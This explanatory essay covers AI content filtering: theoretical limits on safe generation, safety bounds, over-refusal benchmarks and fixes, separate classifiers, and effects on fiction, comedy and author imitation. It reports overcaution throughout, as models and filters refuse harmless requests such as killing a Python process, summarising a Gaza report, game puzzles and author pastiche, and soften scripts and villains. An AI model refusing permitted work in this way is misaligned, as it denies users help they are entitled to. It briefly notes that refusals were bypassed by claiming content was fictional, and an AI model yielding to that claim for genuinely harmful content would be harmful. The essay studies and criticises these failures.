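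Kleinberg and Wei found that when strings lie along a line, each possible target has an exact best score between zero and one half, and one generator can achieve the best score for every target. But texts vary in more than one way, and language models represent them as points in a space with many dimensions. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also placed strings on grids with two or more dimensions and measured coverage in boxes, including long, thin ones.

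There, one generator can no longer always be best for every target. They constructed a collection with one special language, *K*₀. One generator can guarantee a density of one quarter for *K*₀, and a different one can guarantee one half for all the other languages. But if a single generator guarantees *x* for *K*₀ and *y* for each of the others, then

$$x+y\le\tfrac12$$

A generator that achieves one half for the other languages can guarantee nothing for *K*₀. Kleinberg and Wei's rough explanation is that each block of four neighbouring points provides at most one useful output. The generator can use that output to fill a horizontal strip or a vertical one, but not both, and must choose before it has enough evidence to identify the target language.

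Kleinberg and Wei conclude that designers need to decide which targets matter most before optimising a generator. A company that wanted one chatbot to serve both crime novelists and schoolchildren might face a similar choice. The theorem does not show that those two uses conflict, because Kleinberg and Wei built their collection to produce a conflict. They also proved that for languages with a simpler nesting structure, one generator can come as close as desired to one half for every target, provided the measure leaves out boxes that contain very few strings for their size.

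### How low can the error rate go?

The impossibility theorems describe the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the languages and the order of the examples, and the learner never finds out whether its outputs were acceptable. Real companies receive complaints and can correct their filters. More importantly, a learner that can't avoid every mistake might still make very few.

*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives a learner for the ordinary game that makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, rounded down, on a finite list of *N* candidates. For a million candidates, that is 19 mistakes. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1. The learner outputs the string whose candidates have the most total weight, and the adversary then reveals a string from the true language *K*. The learner discards every candidate that lacks the adversary's string and doubles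 the weight of those that contain it but lack the learner's. The total weight never increases, while each mistake doubles the weight of *K*. With a million candidates, the total starts at 1,000,000, so a twentieth mistake is impossible because it would give *K* a weight of 1,048,576.

Panigrahi and colleagues let the learner keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. A learner that is wrong only on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 mistakes in the first million rounds, and its error rate keeps falling towards zero. For some collections too large to list, a learner can meet this standard even though no learner could ever stop making mistakes completely. For others, the adversary can prevent the learner from producing even one correct string. Tolerating mistakes doesn't always increase breadth either. In one collection, no learner can guarantee more than a vanishing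 share of *K*, whatever its error rate.

These are still mistakes of correctness, and nineteen wrong strings might matter much less than one harmful one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) address harm directly in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Given a single prompt and a test that labels any text as harmful or harmless, they calculate limits on the probability that the model's reply will be labelled harmful.

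They get an upper limit by sampling. If *n* replies all pass, a standard statistical method gives an upper limit of

$$\overline{p}=1-\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

where *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A hundred clean replies give an upper limit of 3.6%. To bring it down to one in a million, a company would need about 3.7 million clean replies.

Sampling can show that a rare failure is possible only if one turns up. Nazeri and colleagues therefore treat the model's possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, and use patterns in the model's internal activity to search the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. They then add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. Unexplored branches can only increase this total, so it is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply, even if the search was poorly guided.

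In one experiment on a small Llama model, samples totalling about 1,000 tokens contained no harmful reply, which put an upper limit of 4.9% on the probability of one. With the same number of tokens, the tree search showed that the probability was at least 6 in 10 million. More sampling would narrow this wide gap. Both limits also depend on how harm is tested. In several of the experiments, the test was a short list of words, so it would flag a warning that contained one of them and miss a dangerous reply that contained none.

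The method also assumes that once a text has become harmful, nothing that follows can make it harmless. That is true for a list of banned words, since later words can't remove an earlier one, but it is less true of meaning. For example, "The house will be empty until Sunday" might look like a tip for a burglar, but if the next sentence explains where to find the cat food, it is probably a note to a cat sitter.

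### What "fully safe" can mean

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a mathematical argument that language models with filters "can never be completely safe". If "completely safe" means that no reply could help anyone do harm in any setting, a company can't promise it for a machine that says anything useful. Even a machine limited to a fixed list of sentences would not meet that standard, because "Yes" can be a dangerous answer.

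The company can make narrower promises. It can guarantee that a generator will never output a certain word, or anything outside a list. If harm is defined narrowly enough, a learning algorithm can in theory reach a point after which it produces nothing harmful, although nobody may be able to tell when it has reached it. The company can also promise that a generator that writes freely has a low probability of failure, as long as it names the prompt, the test and the level of confidence. For example, if about 3,700 sampled replies to a prompt all passed a test, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand replies to that prompt would fail it. A different prompt would require new samples, and people would still have to judge whether the test was a good measure of harm.

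## How often do present filters block harmless requests, and can that be reduced?

A stricter filter misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. The filter scores each text for how likely it is to break a rule, and the company blocks everything that scores above a threshold. Harmful texts usually score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, since a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a drug.

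The cost rises quickly as the company tries to catch everything. Suppose that each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width, and that the curves are far enough apart for the filter to catch 95% of harmful requests while blocking 0.5% of harmless ones. If the company then moves only the threshold, it gets these results:

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| 82% | 0.05% |
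| 95% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 2.9% |
| 99.9% | 13% |

The last few harmful requests are the ones that look most like harmless requests, so catching them means blocking many more harmless ones. To catch more harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones, the company needs a filter that is better at telling them apart.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in fifty of its blocks is correct. If it wrongly blocks only 0.05% and still catches 95%, it stops about 500 harmless requests, and roughly one block in six is correct. The filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,500 for half of its blocks to be correct.

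The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of the million were harmful, the filter with the 0.5% rate would stop 9,500 harmful requests and about 4,950 harmless ones. A stricter filter is therefore easier to justify on a service that attracts a lot of abuse than on one whose users mostly want help with homework. The severity of the harm matters too, since blocking 5,000 harmless requests may be justified if it stops 95 attempts at something terrible.

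### How researchers measure over-refusal

Models rarely refuse plainly harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe, so researchers test them with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which a programmer might ask in order to stop a running program. A model will refuse if it reacts to the word "kill" or interprets "python" as the snake.

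Two early collections of such prompts are still in use. For XSTest (2023), experts wrote and checked 250 harmless prompts. For OR-Bench (2024), a language model generated the prompts from a list of toxic words, and other models checked them. Its hard set has 1,319 prompts. Automatic generation makes larger tests possible, but it relies on models to classify prompts as harmless.

The share of harmless prompts that a model refuses can vary greatly between tests, so an over-refusal rate means little without the name of the test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 wrongly refused 11% of prompts in one collection, 44% in another and 65% in the hard part of OR-Bench (*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, 2025).

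The grading method also matters. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for certain words, while Zhang and colleagues had another language model judge each reply. A word search takes little computing power and is easy to repeat, but it might count "I'm sorry to hear that your Python process has frozen" as a refusal.

### What 2026 models score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives rates for five of the company's models. Anthropic tested them on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects and on clearly harmful prompts, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran each test through the developer interface with no added instructions, and again with the standing instructions that its website, claude.ai, puts before every conversation.

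| Model | Harmless prompts refused, developer interface | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai | Harmful prompts assisted, developer interface | Harmful prompts assisted, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered | 2.91% | not offered |

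The margins of error are small, such as 0.06 percentage points for Fable 5.1's rate of 0.34%. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, each model gave tens of thousands of replies, though many may answer translations or repeats of the same prompts.

The website's instructions work much like a stricter threshold. They cut Fable 5.1's failures on harmful prompts by more than 90% but added 34 wrong refusals per 10,000 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Most companies would accept that trade-off. But on claude.ai, Sonnet 5 did worse than Fable 5 on both harmless and harmful prompts, so some models are better than others at telling the two apart.

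Earlier models had similarly low rates. A LessWrong commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, gives refusal rates on harmless prompts of 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so small differences between these figures and those in the table mean little.

These tests cover only the models' own refusals. Anthropic ran them without the separate classifiers it adds in production, so users can encounter more blocks than the table shows.

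### Why models refuse harmless lookalikes

A language model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, which its layers revise in turn before the model writes its first word. Researchers compare these lists to find out which prompts the model treats as similar.

Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the lists to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, using 100 of each. The classifiers worked well in all three small models they studied, but treated 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench much like the malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues also identified the words that each layer of Llama 3 was closest to producing. These were words such as "sure" and "glad" for ordinary prompts, "sorry" and "unfortunately" for malicious ones, and a mixture for the OR-Bench prompts.

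This result partly reflects how they trained the classifiers. If the ordinary prompts were mostly about innocuous subjects, the classifiers may have learned to recognise dangerous subjects instead of dangerous requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes. In the smallest version of Llama 2, the two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32, then increasingly overlapped in later layers. The model apparently detects the difference but does not use it. However, this evidence comes from plots that reduce thousands of numbers to two, so the groups may still differ in ways the plots don't show.

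Safety training makes the confusion worse by spreading refusals to similar prompts. Lu and colleagues trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked similar. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms".

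The obvious remedy is to train models on correct, helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Chen and colleagues did this with 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 of these lookalikes. Wrong refusals on hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 74% to 34% in the smallest Llama 2 but rose from 38% to 42% in Google's Gemma 7B. Even with correct answers in their training data, the models still learned to refuse some harmless prompts.

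Chen and colleagues explain this through gradients, which determine how each example changes the model's parameters. Refusals are repetitive, so the changes from harmful examples point in nearly the same direction and add up. Helpful answers about Python processes and job cuts have little in common, so their changes point in different directions.

To see what this does to a harmless prompt *x*, let *m* measure how much the model prefers refusing it to answering it:

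$$m=\log P(\text{refusal}\mid x)-\log P(\text{answer}\mid x)$$

One small training step on harmful examples changes *m* by approximately

$$\Delta m\approx\eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{answer}})\cdot g_{\text{harm}}$$

where *η* is the size of the step and *g*<sub>harm</sub> is the combined gradient of the harmful examples. The other two gradients are those that would teach the model to refuse *x* or to answer it. Chen and colleagues found that *g*<sub>harm</sub> resembled *g*<sub>refuse</sub> more than *g*<sub>answer</sub>. Training on harmful prompts therefore tends to push the model towards refusing *x* as well, although no label tells it to. If each step added 0.04 to *m*, fifty steps would make a refusal about seven times as likely relative to the helpful answer. The correctly labelled lookalikes push the other way, but their scattered effects may not be enough to cancel this.

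Reducing a model's general tendency to refuse would not solve the problem. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified 11 directions in models' internal activity that correspond to different kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or saying that a question is incomplete. Strengthening any of them made models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Each direction worked like a filter's threshold, so solving the problem requires a better way to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

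### Teaching a model to tell them apart

Lu and colleagues separate the two groups before safety training begins. Their method, contrastive refinement, uses 250 harmless lookalikes and 500 harmful prompts to adjust the model's early and middle layers, while the later layers stay fixed. This makes the model's internal representations of prompts more alike within each group and less alike between groups. They then train the model in the usual way to refuse harmful prompts.

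Chen and colleagues combine a similar step with a change to the gradients. They find the ten directions that account for most of the harmful examples' effect on the model and remove them from the lookalikes' gradients. The model then learns to answer lookalikes along directions that its refusal training mostly does not change. They leave the harmful examples' gradients unchanged, because weakening them might make the model less safe, so some of the pull towards refusal remains.

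Zhang and colleagues adjust a model's internal representations while retraining it to resist harmful requests. They give less weight to the harmful examples that most resemble harmless requests. They also train the model on refusals that come after the start of a harmful reply, so that it has more context before it declines.

The table shows wrong refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench and unsafe replies on each team's own safety tests. "Before" means the model after ordinary safety training for Lu and Chen, and the model as its developer released it for Zhang.

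| Method | Model | Wrong refusals, before → after | Unsafe replies, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% → 17% | 28% → 19% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 42% → 30% | 2.3% → 1.2% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 34% → 23% | 2.1% → 1.4% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 41% → 27% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 65% → 39% | 14% → 9% |
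| | Mistral 7B | 15% → 28% | 46% → 12% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 19% → 18% | 18% → 17% |

In seven of the nine cases, wrong refusals fell by roughly 30% to 60%, and unsafe replies rose by at most two percentage points. Moving a threshold could not have achieved this progress. The old trade-off remained in Mistral, which became much safer but refused almost twice as many harmless prompts. It still did better than with the strictest defence Zhang and colleagues tested on it, which cut successful attacks to 4% but wrongly refused 94% of the OR-Bench prompts.

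The gains may be smaller when other researchers test the method. Chen and colleagues retrained contrastive refinement on their own data and compared it with ordinary safety training. On the larger Llama 2, contrastive refinement reduced wrong refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts only from 41% to 38%, and it increased them on XSTest from 10% to 16%. This doesn't refute the original result, because they used different models and were promoting a rival method, but it is a reason to trust the original result slightly less.

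Contrastive refinement can also make answers worse in other ways. A language model compared answers from the refined and ordinary versions of the two larger models, and rated the refined ones better only 46% of the time. All the models in the table are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs testing on larger models.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

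Since GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI has rewarded its models for giving partial answers, which it calls safe completions, so the model doesn't always have to decide whether a request is innocent. Someone who asks how to open a locked door without the key might get an explanation of how locks work and advice to call a locksmith. This gives a person who is locked out some help without helping a burglar much.

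OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary or judgmental warnings. OpenAI tested the model without its outside safeguards, on difficult conversations drawn from real use. Astra's training included many other changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to safe completions alone.

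Partial answers are also harder to grade. If an apprentice locksmith asks a detailed question and gets only a general explanation, a test that counts refusals will record the reply as a success. It is also difficult to judge when a reply has allowed too much. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injecting a drug, then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many replies of this kind as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A doctor who works with addicts might have passed some of them.

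### Separate classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models, trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that they raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, with about a fortieth of the computation of a simpler classifier that examined every exchange. Per million requests, extra refusals fell from about 3,800 to about 500.

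Checking in two stages saves much of the computing. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter first runs a small probe on the model's internal activity in every conversation. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a larger classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block.

However, better classifiers have not always meant fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* says that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is not a false positive rate, since some of the blocked requests were harmful and one session can contain many requests. Still, 5% is a hundred times 0.05%, and Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes blocked harmless requests.

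A block on Fable 5 usually inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the system passes a flagged request to another Claude model, which is capable but knows less about biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong commentary, argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable without the safeguards, so users are better off getting the weaker model 5% of the time than having no access to Fable at all. The commentary still calls for Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

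The argument works for an average user, but filters block questions in some fields far more often than in others. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of Fable 5's tasks, mostly science questions, were sent to the weaker model. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist who chooses Fable may therefore get the weaker model nearly all the time.

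Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks. A company can thus improve its classifiers but also set a stricter threshold, which offsets some of the reduction in false positives. If models keep becoming more capable, the false positive rate may fall more slowly than the technology would allow.

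### Do the tests resemble real use?

Academic benchmarks greatly exaggerate how often an ordinary user meets a wrong refusal, because they consist of prompts chosen because they are likely to cause one. Most people rarely ask, for example, how to kill a computer process. OpenAI built a difficult test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that refuses 30% of the prompts in OR-Bench might refuse almost nothing that a particular person asks. Anthropic's rates suggest that the leading models rarely refuse harmless requests that are short and clearly worded.

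But tests made of suspicious-looking prompts can miss failures unrelated to suspicious words. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Fable 5's filter switched to the weaker model at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one whose only message was "hello!". Benchmark prompts would not have revealed this problem, and it can't be seen in an average rate of less than 5%.

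Real requests can also include documents. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a think tank's report and a magazine article about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content", and refused again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok provided summaries. A rate can't be estimated from one person's experience, but this case shows that a filter can refuse a plainly harmless request about grim material. Short test questions would not detect this kind of over-refusal.

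A sample of real conversations makes a better test. Anthropic took security-related traffic from two earlier Claude models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1's filter blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than the filters for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If the language model that picked the sessions misjudges some of the same harmless work as the filter, the test won't count those blocks as mistakes.

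## What do restrictions do to literature and art?

Crime novels, tragedies and war films show terrible things, usually without recommending them. In *Macbeth*, hired killers murder a boy in front of his mother. A filter on violence against children might block this scene, even though the scene doesn't teach anyone how to commit a murder.

Filters that block any mention of a subject do the most harm to fiction. A filter that looks for usable instructions should block much less fiction, because stories rarely need them. Readers of a poisoning mystery want to know who put the powder in the tea and why, and few will notice if the dose is wrong. But a company can't exempt all fiction, since someone who wants a real recipe could ask for a story in which a chemist recites one. The filter has to check whether the recipe would work in real life.

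### From AI Dungeon to television scripts

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story after each of the player's moves. In April 2021, when the game ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, its developer, Latitude, added a filter because some players were generating sexual scenes involving children. Players complained that the filter also caught innocent lines, such as one mentioning an eight-year-old laptop, and that Latitude's staff were reading private stories it had flagged.

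Two years later, researchers asked ChatGPT to write episodes of existing television shows, and it frequently refused. According to Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity*, ChatGPT responded to a summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode with a red warning about OpenAI's usage policies instead of a script.

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) measured how much popular television OpenAI's moderation system would flag. The system was a classifier that scored text in eleven categories, including violence, harassment and sexual content, and flagged any text whose score passed the threshold in at least one.

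The researchers collected 3,309 synopses covering every first-season episode of 100 popular American shows. They replaced the characters' names with letters to make the models less likely to recall the real episodes, then had GPT-3.5 write two scripts from each synopsis and GPT-4 write one. They also found a real script for 81 of the shows.

| Scripts | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |
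| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

Violence was the most common reason for flagging. The shows whose GPT-3.5 scripts the system flagged most often were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*. Animated shows, a group that includes *South Park*, scored high for harassment. The system also flagged 71% of the real scripts rated TV-14, meaning unsuitable for children under 14, although OpenAI allowed 13-year-olds to use ChatGPT.

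At the time, ChatGPT's website hid some flagged text behind a red notice but left milder cases readable under an orange one. The moderation scores don't distinguish the two, so 69% is the share of scripts the system flagged, and ChatGPT would have hidden fewer.

The table doesn't establish that the models wrote tamer television than people do, because the real scripts averaged 11,728 words, about twenty times as long as the generated ones. If every stretch of 576 words had an independent 18% chance of setting off a flag, the system would flag 98% of real scripts (1 − 0.82^20). The true effect of length is smaller because violent scenes cluster in violent shows, but it could still explain the whole gap.

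The longest synopses, which describe an episode scene by scene, provide better evidence that GPT-4 toned stories down. The system flagged these prompts more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, and Mahomed and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been writing the episode they asked for. A screenwriter who sees a red notice can rephrase the request, but would have to read more carefully to notice that a stabbing in the synopsis has become an argument in the script.

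OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the leading models of 2026 refuse very few harmless requests that are short and clear. The audit is therefore out of date, but softened scripts could still be a problem because tests that count refusals don't detect them, just as they don't detect partial answers.

### Jokes and villains

Comedians often need to be offensive on purpose. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues had 20 professional comedians spend about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard. Half took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and the other half online. Afterwards, they gave the tools an average score of 54.6 out of 100 on the Creativity Support Index, where 90 is considered excellent and 50 mediocre.

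In group discussions, the comedians complained that the models wouldn't help with sexual material, dark humour or offensive jokes. One who writes dark material said the model stopped producing any because it "sort of thought I was going to commit suicide." Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, from her own point of view, and got a statement about respect and inclusion. A third had trouble getting a monologue about an Asian woman but could get one for a white man. A rule meant to protect a minority can keep its members from getting help with jokes about their own lives.

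Several comedians wanted to do the moderating themselves. Comedians often start with a joke that goes too far and then tone it down, which they can't do if the model refuses to write the first draft. One suggested letting performers set the filters.

They also complained that the material was dull. One participant compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Six called the output bland or generic, and many said they had to supply the punchlines themselves. Some of the reasons they gave had nothing to do with filters. For example, the model had no life experience to draw on and no information about whether the audience was in Los Angeles or Raleigh.

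Mirowski and colleagues expected complaints about censorship and blandness, and their discussion questions raised both subjects, which may have encouraged the complaints. They also had no unfiltered model for comparison. On the other hand, they recruited comedians who already used AI in their work and probably liked it more than most comedians do.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested fictional villains more systematically by having models play characters from every level of a moral scale, with personalities drawn from a list of 77 traits. The portrayals became steadily less faithful as the characters became less moral. The largest drop in faithfulness came at the step to selfish characters, and the traits that models portrayed worst included "deceitful" and "manipulative".

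The researchers blame safety training, which discourages models from deceiving and manipulating people. Deceit may also be harder to write, since Iago has to sound honest to Othello and false to the audience in the same speech. But difficulty alone would not explain why general conversational ability was a poor guide to how well a model played villains. Models with especially strong safety training were affected more than others, which supports the researchers' explanation. Models differ in many other ways, though, so comparing versions of one model with and without safety training would be a stronger test.

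A novelist might get a complete, fluent chapter from such a model and find that the blackmailer in it is merely rude.

### Harmless game designs refused in 2026

Newer models still refuse some fiction outright. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tests how well models can help design interactive fiction, in which the reader's choices change the story. Its tasks include writing dialogue, inventing characters, designing puzzles and building whole games.

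Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and refused them again when they were repeated. Two of the prompts asked for puzzles, one for a system of rules, and one for a plot to fit an existing outline. Perhaps the cybersecurity filter mistakes puzzles for break-in plans because puzzles are usually about getting past an obstacle. Image generators can make similar mistakes. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

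Koenitz and colleagues got past some refusals from the models they tested by trying again, and others by adding that the content was fictitious, which a hacker could also claim dishonestly.

When asked about a game character's childhood fear of bananas, one model declined for a reason unrelated to safety filters. It replied that it knew of no such game and that inventing details "would just be making things up". That is a good rule for an encyclopedia, but fiction requires invention. Koenitz and colleagues solved the problem by telling models to act as narrative designers.

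The refusals did little damage to Fable 5's overall result. It came second on the main leaderboard, with 11.72 points out of 15, behind Claude Opus 5 with 12.04. The grader was another Claude model, which might have favoured both, although Koenitz and colleagues removed the models' names from the work it graded.

### Why the stories resemble each other

A model that answers every request can still write dull fiction. Companies start with a base model, which has learned to continue all kinds of text, and train it further to follow instructions, behave safely and give answers that people like. This post-training makes the model much more useful, but it can also narrow the range of its ideas. For example, someone who asks for ten fairy tales may get ten stories about a kind girl in a forest.

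Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured this in two model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. They had each base model and its post-trained version write many stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model then labeled eight features of each story in one word each, such as its location, genre and main character's name.

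They measured variety by entropy. For one feature, such as location, this is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of stories with label *i*. If the stories are spread evenly over eight locations, the entropy is 3 bits. If seven out of eight take place in a forest and the rest in a village, it is only 0.54 bits.

Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones. After post-training, all the models' stories were much less varied, and the larger models generally showed less variety than the smaller ones. NoveltyBench, a 2025 test of whether models can give several distinct answers to the same request, had already found this reversal. Springer and colleagues showed that it mostly persists when people ask for variety. Having the model brainstorm first, or write several different stories at once, increased variety but didn't restore it to the base model's level.

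Their explanation separates the choice of an idea from the writing of it. If *x* is the request, *y* a story and *z* the idea behind the story, then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

*R* is how often the model chooses each idea, and *Q* is how it turns that idea into a story. Companies want post-training to improve *Q*, so that the model writes well and does what the user asked. But if most training stories are about brave orphans, the model also learns to choose brave orphans more often, which changes *R*. Larger models copy the examples more closely and so lose more variety. Springer and colleagues also found that adding post-training examples made the loss worse.

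They prevented most of this loss of variety. In the first stage of training, they put a short description before each document, with details such as its topic and the people in it. They included descriptions again during post-training but stopped it from changing how the model predicts them, so the model kept its original range of ideas. The finished model writes a description first, then a story to match. On the fairy-tale test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary post-training would have removed. Models can therefore learn to follow instructions without losing most of their variety.

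It is unclear how much of the loss comes from safety training. The released models were trained to be helpful, tidy and safe together, so comparing them with their base models shows only the combined effect. The explanation does not depend on safety training, because any narrow set of examples should have the same result, including a thousand cheerful stories about dragons. Springer and colleagues also cite studies in which variety fell after preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers could measure safety training's share by post-training two copies of a base model on the same examples, except that one copy gets no safety examples, and comparing the stories they write.

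Without that comparison, it seems reasonable to attribute the forests and orphans to post-training in general, and the weak villains mainly to safety training. If so, removing every filter would have let the comedians write about more subjects, but the jokes might still have been bland.

More training can also give a model a distinctive voice. University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes models trained further on the books of individual authors. The models had trouble imitating Tony Tulathimutte, whose transgressive humour and sudden changes of tone are hard to reproduce without becoming "generic or sanitized". Safety training may have had little to do with this trouble, because Tulathimutte has also written fewer books than the others, which gave the model less to learn from.

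Sameness is harder for an individual user to notice than a refusal. A writer who asks for one fairy tale may be happy with a story about an orphan in a forest and not realize that many other writers have been given much the same story. Springer and colleagues cite evidence that people's writing can become less diverse when they use language models to help.

### Imitating famous authors

In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing more requests to write like a named author, apparently for reasons mostly unrelated to safety. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) dates the change to the second half of the month. On 15 July, the research outlet No Latency published a comparison of five chatbots in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July, Ars Technica found that it also avoided requests to imitate Charles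 Dickens and Ernest Hemingway.

Other journalists got similar results. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026) reports refusals for both living and dead authors. When Engadget asked for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, ChatGPT answered that her "works are still under copyright". For *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, Keverenge (2026) asked ChatGPT to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in Stephen King's style. It declined to copy his style closely and offered a version with conversational narration and creeping dread. It did not refuse to imitate Shakespeare or Christopher Marlowe.

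The motive is probably copyright, but this is a guess. Authors are suing OpenAI for training its models on their books, and one complaint cites ChatGPT's ability to produce text similar to copyrighted work. The answer about Christie mentions copyright, and Shakespeare's works are not under copyright. But Dickens died in 1870, so a rule based on copyright should allow imitations of his novels too. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment, and its published rules from the previous December contained nothing about imitating authors in text.

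The refusals also seem to go further than the law requires. American copyright protects an author's particular sentences but not a general style, although an imitation can infringe if it comes too close to the original. Christie's earliest novels are out of copyright in the United States.

Writers can get around the restriction fairly easily. Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*, notes that describing an author's style without naming the author might still work. When No Latency asked other chatbots to imitate living authors, Google's Gemini did so without objection, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot did so with caveats, and only Perplexity refused, as ChatGPT had. ChatGPT's substitutes may be worse than a real imitation. When asked to write like John Steinbeck, it produced a 750-word Depression-era story of its own, and Hajdari writes that such homages often read flatter than the originals.

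This restriction could help some writers and hinder others. Writers have long learned by writing pastiche, and parody depends on it. But King earns his living from his writing, and the law professor Robert Brauneis says that before AI, nobody could imitate individual creators' styles so well and so cheaply. The Authors Guild advises writers not to use AI to mimic others. The threat to a writer's income is a fair argument for refusing to imitate King, but a much weaker one for refusing to imitate Dickens, who is dead.

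### Constraints that writers choose

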